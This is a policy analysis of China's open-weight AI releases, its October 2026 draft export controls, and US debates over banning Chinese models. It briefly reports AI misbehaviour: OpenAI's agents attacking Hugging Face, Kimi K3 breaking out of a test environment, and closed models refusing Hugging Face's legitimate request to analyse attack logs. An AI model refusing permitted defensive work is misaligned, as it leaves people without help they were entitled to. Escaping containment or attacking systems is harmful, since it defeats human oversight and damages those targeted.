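Restricting open release would hurt China's standing abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as China's "secret sauce" for winning foreign trust. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks the stakes could be enormous for China's AI industry, and even higher for the foreign startups and research institutions that rely on its models. She reads the October export proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, not that it is about to.

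Chinese companies could still sell access to closed models, but many foreign customers might refuse it. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, as saying in 2025 that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". If he is right, a rule that let foreigners use Chinese models only through Chinese servers would hurt companies much more than the loss of downloads alone.

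Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (known in Chinese as Zhipu), has defended openness on security grounds. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he wrote in an internal memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. His company depends on open releases for much of its reputation, so he has an interest in making this argument. But officials who accepted it could relax controls without feeling that they were putting growth ahead of security.

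*From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) also describes open weights as a defence of China's security and sovereignty. Any official who agrees will see a ban on releasing them as itself a security risk.

These costs make a ban on all open models unlikely, but they are a weaker argument against limiting a few of the strongest, since small models account for most downloads. For now, officials seem to prefer supervision. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, days after the Commerce Ministry began requiring companies to register certain technology exports, a CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

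### Keeping technology at home or reducing danger everywhere

A government might stop a company from publishing a model to keep valuable technology from rivals or to keep a dangerous capability from everyone. Either motive could lead to the same kind of ban, but the bans would cover different models and end under different conditions.

Most of what Beijing did in 2026 is consistent with wanting to keep technology in China. The Straits Times reports that in April the planning ministry ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China, and that in June the government tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The newspaper also reports that the government investigated Manus and other startups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export controls. None of these steps would do much to stop a terrorist from misusing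 a model. Restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use would not do much either, since criminals inside China could still get them and a single user could leak the weights.

Official fear of Mythos is another reason to think Beijing will restrict open release. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Withholding Chinese weights would not protect China from an American model. But Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has said China needs to develop its own Mythos, and a government that followed his advice would have a reason to keep the result to itself.

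The October proposal covered 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones as well as AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors described AI, solar and biotechnology as industries in which China "holds a growing edge". The solar controls are presumably meant more to protect that lead than to prevent misuse.

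Some evidence suggests that Beijing is also concerned about worldwide danger. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, warned in October that non-state actors or malicious groups could use technologies covered by the proposed controls, such as those that let AI write and modify malicious code by itself, to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity". The spokesperson said the controls would also help keep AI under human control.

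However, the harms the spokesperson described in detail were attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, which any state would want to prevent at home. The ministry also proposed an easier permit for open-sourcing, whereas a government concerned mainly with worldwide misuse would probably be strictest about open release.

The evidence therefore suggests that Beijing mainly wants to control Chinese technology and protect the Chinese state, and that worldwide safety is a lesser motive. These motives overlap most in cybersecurity, because a published model could help people attack China as easily as anyone else. They overlap least when a dangerous model is of little value to a rival government. For example, a small model trained on virology data might reveal no technique that Washington lacks, so officials guarding China's technological lead could let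 a company publish it, even though a coalition to limit open release would want to stop it.

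## The view that there is no Western restraint for China to stay out of

No group of Western states or firms has agreed to limit open weights. The pacing proposals of 2026 do not oblige anyone to withhold a model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common rule. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not forbid them to publish. In the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, the government encourages open release. On this view, a Chinese company that publishes its weights is doing what Washington asks American companies to do, and it is wrong to call China a holdout from a rule that nobody else has adopted.

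### American policy encourages open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The administration argued that startups can use such models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also wanted leading open models "founded on American values", because models that became global standards would have "geostrategic value".

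The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It offers modest practical support, with easier access to computing power for startups and academics and help for smaller businesses that want to adopt open models. Other parts call for security assessments and biosecurity measures, but the section on open models does not make publication depend on their results or set a level of capability above which a developer should keep the weights private.

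Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The administration evidently decided to compete for the world's developers anyway. A month later, China's State Council gave its officials similar instructions for partly similar reasons.

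President Trump has also rejected international rules. On 19 November 2026 he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of "SI", his term for AI. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as adding that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

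In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, according to a Chinese foreign ministry account cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no agreed safety mechanism. Trump, then, rejects global AI rules in general more openly than Xi does. However, Xi gave up little by making his call, which, as reported, did not mention open weights.

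American companies also publish models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Google publishes the Gemma series, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS in 2025. Any of these companies could now publish a stronger model without breaking an American commitment to withhold it.

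### The dispute over banning Chinese models

The restrictions the administration considered in 2026 were on Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models as early as summer 2025. The administration endorsed open models in its Action Plan that same summer. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the drafts until the success of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes strengthened their opponents.

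The dispute became public in the week after Moonshot announced K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and suggested that it had also evaded controls on Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban, which they called "a tax on intelligence" because it would deny them cheap models.

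Senior officials then debated options including sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting. An earlier summary, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models on security grounds.

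After the protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over distillation. In November officials were discussing a milder step, which would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese AI. Reuters described this as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Federal agencies are not consistent either, since a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

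All these measures target suppliers by nationality. Sanctions on Moonshot would cover its paid API as well as its downloadable models, while Meta could keep publishing its own. Making American hosts liable for Chinese models would not stop anyone from downloading the same weights in another country or running an equally capable American model in the United States. Bans on particular dangerous models would come closer to a limit on release if Washington based them on tested capabilities and applied the tests to American models too. The officials whose discussions leaked were considering only Chinese models. The Decoder noted that K3 still trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

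A successful ban could therefore have reduced China's share of the American market while leaving the world's supply of dangerous open models almost unchanged. It might have affected that supply indirectly by making Chinese developers' work less profitable. But a restraint coalition could not present such a ban to Beijing as a sacrifice that China should match.

### The industry letter and its signatories

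On 24 July, as officials debated, technology companies published the open letter that Amodei answered in his July statement on open weights (text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argued that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to treat all distillation as theft.

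After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused the task on security grounds. It used open models on its own machines instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The case shows that open models can help defenders, but it does not show that defenders need the weights of the strongest model, or that the benefit to defenders outweighs the benefit to attackers from the same weights.

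Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on the first day, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Most of the prominent signatories have a commercial reason to want open models, and some have reasons both for and against them.

| Company | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed, and launched an alliance for open AI security tools | Sells the chips that run AI, so each additional model creates demand (Axios) |
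| Microsoft | Signed; published the letter | Sells access to open models through its cloud (The Decoder) |
| Google | Signed within days | Sells access to open models and makes Gemma, but its strongest models are closed |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | Sells closed models and faces price pressure from Chinese ones |
| Startups such as Perplexity | Signed | Can build products without paying frontier prices for every task |
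| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and, like OpenAI, is preparing to list its shares |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to determine. The New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Fortune (2026) met OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 23 July and got the clear impression that he did not support a ban, though he did not say so explicitly. When asked about one, he repeated that OpenAI believed in access. OpenAI told the Times that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. A company could sincerely hold all these positions, since it can favour open models and still object to ones copied from its own products. It would also gain from keeping open models legal while making Chinese ones harder to buy.

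Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. His remark applies to both sides and does not show that either is wrong about the risks, but it does mean that the number of signatories is poor evidence about those risks. The blogger Simon Willison, who has no chips or cloud service to sell, read the letter as an attempt to dissuade Washington from limiting open models on safety grounds (*Open letters about AI development*, Willison 2026).

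### Beijing's containment argument

Chinese officials describe American restrictions as attempts to keep China behind. Their complaint goes back to a principle in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government held that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Xi applied this principle in Shanghai in July 2026 when he objected, without naming the United States, to countries that stretch the idea of national security.

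On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the remote use of American chips. Suppliers must now get a licence before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. The next day China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of overextending the concept of national security and breaking understandings between the two countries, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service. He said China would take the measures needed to protect its rights and interests. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded similarly to the disclosure plan, telling Reuters that Beijing opposed politicising trade and technology.

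State media go further than the diplomats. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the proposed bans to fear of losing a technological monopoly. The experts are not officials, but the newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and would probably not print their argument if Beijing rejected it.

So far Beijing has used the argument against limits on chips and market access. Nobody has yet formally proposed to China a ceiling on the capability of openly released models, but the argument would easily extend to one, because even a neutrally worded ceiling would burden China more than the United States. American companies earn most of their AI revenue from closed models and could keep selling them, while Chinese companies rely on open releases to win foreign customers who don't trust a Chinese API. If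 China accepted the ceiling, it would give up its best method of catching up at a time chosen by the United States.

Amodei's plan strengthens Beijing's suspicion because it combines safety coordination with keeping China behind. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which of the two aims a limit on Chinese releases would serve.

The argument for an equal right to develop AI does not extend to a right to give every capability to everyone, just as an equal right to develop chemistry does not include a right to publish recipes for nerve agents. Beijing already recognises the difference, since its officials have discussed withholding the strongest Chinese models from foreigners. Its objection is better understood as one to rules that Washington writes and can exempt itself from. An arrangement that bound developers in both countries and let each country verify the other's compliance would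 be harder to dismiss as containment.

### The reply: some Americans do hold back

The case against calling China a holdout leaves out the voluntary restraint of some American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, but they make money by selling access, so this alone is weak evidence of restraint. The restricted first release of Mythos is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up potential sales to limit misuse. If a Chinese company had published an equivalent model during that period, it would have undone that precaution.

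The employees who signed the July statement on pacing are also trying to build an arrangement that China could join or refuse. On this reading, China might hold out in the future, and what it does now matters because it affects whether Americans think the attempt is worthwhile.

Competition with China is a standard argument in Washington against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces it through speeches and corporate submissions. When members of Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. At the height of the dispute over K3, David Sacks, the White House's former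 AI policy chief, wrote that the United States would keep winning "as long as we don't sabotage ourselves with unnecessary rules". Trump has also warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation' of AI*, 2026).

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the race. He thinks the sacrifice would not even secure a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, he notes, so any lead gained from deregulation would last only months, while the lost safeguards may be hard to restore. Those figures come from an early measure of model performance, but a more recent estimate still puts the lead at only about half a year.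 A lead this short also weakens the case for unilateral restraint.

### Cause or excuse

Abiri argues that the reasoning survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If he is right, China is mainly an excuse, and opposition to regulation would continue even if China stopped publishing open models.

Much of the evidence supports him. In the Action Plan, the administration said AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", a reason for avoiding regulation that does not depend on China. The industry letter does not mention China. Its signatories warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but they argued mostly from price, competition and control over one's own systems, which would matter just as much without Chinese laboratories. OpenAI has cited Chinese competition in arguing for a lighter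 policy at home, and reportedly cited national security when it pressed for curbs on Chinese rivals. Each position is defensible, but both would help OpenAI's business.

The US government also doesn't act as if the race with China came before everything else. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. An administration that will soften chip controls to protect a trade truce can't plausibly claim that the rivalry leaves no room for any safety rule.

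But some of the concern is genuine. The November chip rule reduces the market for American technology, and officials would have little reason to accept that loss if talk of a race were only meant for voters. China is also a real obstacle for people who want restraint, including Amodei, whose proposal for mandatory testing depends on Chinese agreement. A company asked to withhold an open model that a Chinese rival is about to match has the same problem whether or not it sincerely cares about safety.

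China therefore seems to be a cause of the reluctance to adopt strict limits alone, but more of an excuse for opposing modest domestic rules that would barely slow anyone down. Chinese releases have also pushed Washington towards supporting open models. Officials who wanted to respond to Kimi K3 ended up trying to make American models more competitive, and the "geostrategic value" in the Action Plan comes from having foreigners build on American weights instead of other countries' weights. If China stopped releasing open models, that motive would weaken, but startups would still want cheap models and Nvidia would still want to sell chips. A coalition seeking to limit releases would have to persuade these companies and their allies in Washington, as well as Beijing.

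## What China's draft export rules of October 2026 would stop

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. As drafted, the controls would stop very few open releases, although some foreign commentators feared they would end the supply of open Chinese models. Companies would have to apply before publishing their largest models, but officials promise to approve these applications almost immediately. The controls would do more to slow private licences and foreign takeovers, and they would ban exports of some offensive cyber technology.

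### A proposed list and a registration duty already in force

The ministries want to add the 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. China first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. In *Revising the Technology Export Catalogue, Part 1*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

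These entries are not yet law. The public could comment until 15 November. No final version had appeared by 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still treats the proposal as a consultation draft.

Past revisions suggest that finalizing the draft could take between six months and a year. MOFCOM published an earlier draft in late 2022 and the final list on 21 December 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2024) found in *Changing with the Times* that the ministry had by then narrowed or clarified several of the new high-technology entries after hearing from industry. A January 2025 draft on battery technology became final that July. The AI entries could therefore become final between about April and October 2027, and the thresholds could still change.

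The announcement also created a registration duty, which took effect on the day it appeared and lasts until the revised list does. An exporter of any of the 40 technologies must first register on a MOFCOM website. ET Net's *Ministries Propose to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, gives the four situations that trigger the duty:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
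- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- passing ownership or control of the technology to a foreign entity
- anything else that MOFCOM later specifies

Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must report who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The duty also covers exports that had begun before 16 October but were not complete.

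Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. For now, a company has to tell the ministry about an export covered by the proposed entries but does not need its permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that imposed such an interim duty, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases, since a developer who uploads weights has no particular buyer.

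### Three tests for a controlled model

The main entry on large models restricts what the ministries call core technology. This includes the weights, important saved versions from training, source code, the architecture, and methods for speeding up training or use. It applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) of computing to train it.
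2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

ChinaTalk notes that the compute figure also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. The table below applies the tests to three Chinese models as if they were still unpublished.

| Model | Training compute | Total parameters | Global top ten | Result |
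|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 trillion | Arguable | Controlled because of its size |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Alibaba's largest | No more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 trillion | Arguable | Controlled because of its size |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 trillion | Arguable | Controlled only if it ranks in the top ten |

The compute figures are upper limits. ChinaTalk cites the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated the most compute-intensive Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of 20 October. That is a fifth of the threshold, so no Chinese model yet meets the compute test. The Qwen parameter count comes from the model's name, and the other counts come from the developers.

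Chinese models can be large without using much compute because most of them are mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network at a time. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *A* × *T*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *A* the number of active parameters and *T* the number of tokens in the training text. The "A95B" in the Qwen model's name indicates 95 billion active parameters. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The parameter test therefore does most of the work for now, and developers can avoid it by building a model slightly under two trillion.

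The ranking test is the vaguest of the tests. ChinaTalk reports that the ministries would rely on public evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but they named no ranking body. They could consider overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and a model that does well on just one of these might be covered. DeepSeek led the traffic rankings on the OpenRouter service in early October, so a DeepSeek model could be covered because of its usage despite being too small for the parameter test.

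The ranking test is also hard to apply to a new open model. Before release, a model has no usage and may have no independent test results, so it cannot have a public rank. Unless officials rely on the developer's own results, the test would mostly affect companies that license or deploy abroad a model already in use.

Other entries could cover a model that meets none of the three tests. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the next category down. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that both rules would apply even if the data never left China. The restriction has exceptions, including one for models that meet several safety conditions and whose training data included no more than 0.1% important data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*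 (2026), another law firm's summary, lists further restrictions on AI agents, chip design and the software that runs clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

None of the AI entries that Akin lists depends on a model's abilities in biology. A small model that could help someone make a pathogen could therefore be exported from China unless it fell under another entry, for example by ranking in the top ten for some specialised ability. A restraint coalition would base its limits on the harm a model could do, and a model's size or rank is only a rough guide to that harm.

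### Four ways to take one model abroad

Suppose Moonshot trains a three-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3 in China, using no sensitive state data, and the model has none of the prohibited cyber abilities. If the final rules matched the draft, Moonshot's obligations would depend on how it offered the model to foreigners.

Moonshot could sell API access without an export licence. MOFCOM explained this in questions and answers published with the announcement and reprinted in full by the Chinese technology site IThome (2026). The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and an API customer never receives the weights. The ministry also excluded apps, websites, online software services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This settled a question that had worried Chinese lawyers, since Mondaq's *Compliance for Chinese Technology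 Companies Going Abroad* (2025) had warned that letting foreigners call an algorithm remotely might count as exporting it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that Moonshot would still need to check any technical files it sent to a customer alongside the service.

Publishing the weights would count as an export and require an automatic licence. Moonshot would have to apply for one, but the commerce ministry says companies could "basically" export as soon as they had filed. If the ministry keeps to that, the procedure would add little delay.

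Licensing the weights privately to a foreign company, such as a European cloud provider, would take much longer. Moonshot would still own the technology, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that transferring the right to use it can be an export too. Under the ordinary procedure, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe it, the company applies to the local commerce authorities before serious negotiations begin, and they have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, it can negotiate and sign a contract. It then applies for the licence itself, and MOFCOM has another 15 working days to decide. The official reviews alone could take nine weeks, six of them before serious negotiations could begin.

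Running the model in a foreign data centre would also be an export, even if no customer received the weights, because Moonshot would have to copy them out of China. The ministry would offer the automatic licence if Moonshot used its own overseas cloud, but installing the model on a customer's machines would probably require the ordinary licence. The ministry offered the automatic licence for "relatively controllable" risks and gave a company's own cloud as an example, so it is unclear how officials would treat servers rented from a foreign provider.

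Moonshot would therefore find it easier to give the weights to everyone than to license them to one company. That makes sense if officials want to encourage open source and keep track of valuable private deals, but it does little to keep a dangerous model from spreading. Moonshot might publish the weights first and then sign the paid agreements with resellers that its K3 licence requires. The resellers would be buying rights to weights that anyone could already download, although any private code Moonshot gave them could still need an export licence.

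### Technology already public and the automatic licence

The ministries proposed two concessions for open source. One is a public-domain exemption, under which the controls would not apply to AI technology that has already become public through open-source release, academic papers or other means. According to Akin, the exemption covers both prohibited and restricted AI technologies. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are already available to download, so the rules would not affect their published weights.

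The automatic licence would cover restricted technology that is not yet public, but not prohibited technologies. It would apply to new open releases, to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and to joint research that uses foreign resources. The Korean news site OhmyNews explains in *China Restricts Exports of AI Model and Agent Technology* (2026) that the ministry leaves already published technology alone but treats the publication of a new model as an export.

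A company would still need to file before each controlled release, and releasing without filing would mean exporting without a licence. Officials would learn about a model from the filing before the public could download it, which may matter more to them than the formal approval. Akin notes that MOFCOM has not published all the details of the simplified procedure. Whether the licence is really automatic will depend on how much an application must contain and whether officials could ask for a safety test.

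ChinaTalk says companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules take effect, because the exemption would then protect them permanently. The registration duty already applies to companies, so publishing early would let them avoid the licence but not official attention.

### The prohibited cyber technologies

Some of the strictest AI entries the ministries propose would ban exports completely. One covers AI that generates malicious code or hides it from detection, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance AI agents used in these sensitive settings.

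AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned. Defenders use the same technology to repair their systems, and a ban would prevent Chinese security companies from selling it abroad.

The rules are hardest to apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at attacks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended use rather than rely on its name. A developer might argue that its coding assistant is not an attack tool, but if officials disagreed, the developer could not use the automatic licence. A developer unsure how officials would classify its model can make the model worse at attacks, or keep the weights private and sell access through an API.

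### What Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba did next

Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba were less capable of cyberattacks and better at cyber defence. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model.

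Ding and Anderson linked these changes to the October proposal but quoted no company that gave it as the reason. Companies had other reasons for caution that autumn. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Kimi K3 could break out of a test environment. In early November an official at China's planning ministry announced faster work on safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. American companies were also restricting their most capable cyber models.

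Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a reason unrelated to export law. He told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a level where "it's actually possible to do harm".

The timing is also ambiguous. A company can train a finished model to refuse certain requests within weeks, but it has to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data much earlier. Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI called removing this material a good balance of cost and effectiveness. If Tencent used that method for Hy4, the company must have started before 16 October. But the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing its proposal, so some of them probably knew what was coming.

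The draft explains Tencent's and Moonshot's changes better than Alibaba's. Weakening a model's attack abilities brings in no obvious revenue, and it reduces a risk that the ministries proposed to address with a complete ban. Alibaba could have used the automatic licence, so it didn't need to withhold its weights to satisfy the draft unless it feared that its model came close to the prohibited category. It had also kept flagship models closed in the spring, before any rules were proposed.

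Officials and companies may also have been responding to the same evidence about cyber risk. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3, for example, came about two months before the draft. The draft probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

### Whether openness survives or Beijing has built a switch

Chinese officials and state media say the proposal protects open source. In a Global Times (2026) commentary, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences accused foreign media of exaggerating the controls and ignoring what China had left open. He said the simplified procedure would allow "immediate approval upon filing". The ministry said companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. It also promised extra help with exports that members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, need for training and technology sharing.

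Companies' experience since October supports this view. The state media account that announced DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations on 22 October also said that both had completed their open releases and foreign licences, according to IThome's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Registration*. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17% the following day and Z.ai's more than 8%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In late November the state-owned company China Telecom published the weights of a 285-billion-parameter model, according to unwire.hk's *China Telecom Pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview on Huawei Chips* (2026).

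But these cases do not show how the rules would apply to the largest models. China Telecom's model is far too small for the parameter test. The state media account did not name the models that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, and DeepSeek's largest published model also has fewer than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have registered because it thought its technology met the ranking test or another entry, or just to be safe. It isn't known how quickly officials would approve a new model larger than K3.

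Thorbecke and others see the proposal as a way for Beijing to restrict open releases later. The legal mechanism supports this view, because the two ministries can revise the catalogue by announcement, without new legislation, and MOFCOM says it will keep adjusting the list. If the ministries removed open-sourcing from the cases that qualify for an automatic licence, every new controlled model would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. They could refuse licences to all companies at once or delay a single company's application.

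In July MOFCOM considered a stricter version that would have limited foreigners' ability to download model weights while still letting them use Chinese models through the cloud, according to United Daily News, which cited the Financial Times. Some companies warned that tighter controls could slow Chinese AI development. The ministry's October draft would still leave companies free to sell cloud access, but it would make approval for open releases easy to get. The companies' warnings may have persuaded the ministry, though they would be less persuasive if a Chinese model caused a serious incident.

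Beijing can put a rule in place and rarely use it, as an earlier control on software shows. In August 2020, while President Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. A Chinese trade expert cited by the Taipei Times said the change could cover ByteDance's technology. The entry gave Beijing a say in a sale it cared about but hardly affected ordinary business. The 2025 Mondaq guide observed that the wording could apply to many internet companies' recommendation systems, but that few had applied for licences.

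The ministries have proposed to leave open release almost untouched, but they would gain a convenient way to stop it. Officials can already put pressure on companies informally. A licence requirement would make that power easier to use consistently, and a company that ignored a refusal would be breaking the law. *Who Is China's Stricter Export List Aimed At?* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes the list as a counterweight to American chip controls, which would give Beijing a reason to keep the licence requirement even if it never intended to refuse a licence.

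### The reversed sale of Manus

Beijing acted to stop a transfer of AI technology before it had these rules. Manus, an AI agent startup, moved from Beijing to Singapore in May 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. OhmyNews reports that Chinese authorities then examined whether the company had needed an export licence. In March 2026 they called in its chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred both from leaving the country. In April, after a security review, China's planning ministry ordered the companies to reverse the sale.

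ChinaTalk believes the new registration requirement turns this case into a general rule. Companies must register in four situations, one of which is passing control of Chinese technology to a foreign owner. If the draft becomes final, a similar sale involving restricted technology would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Officials would no longer have to rely on an investment review after a deal was signed.

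Beijing could reverse the sale of Manus because it could identify the buyer and the seller, and because the company's leaders were in China. If Manus had published a model's weights instead of selling itself, officials could have punished the founders but could not have recovered the copies. Under the draft rules, their only chance to prevent such a release would come when the company filed its application.

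## How far Chinese releases undo restraint elsewhere

Under the draft export rules, Chinese companies could keep publishing strong models, so a laboratory elsewhere that withholds a capability has to expect a Chinese equivalent eventually. The effect of its restraint depends on how long the equivalent takes to appear and who can use it. Government testers and independent researchers measured the delay several times in 2026 and found it was between four and eight months.

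### Measuring the release lag

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which that model had caught up with the world's leading model. It used a generous rule, counting the open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

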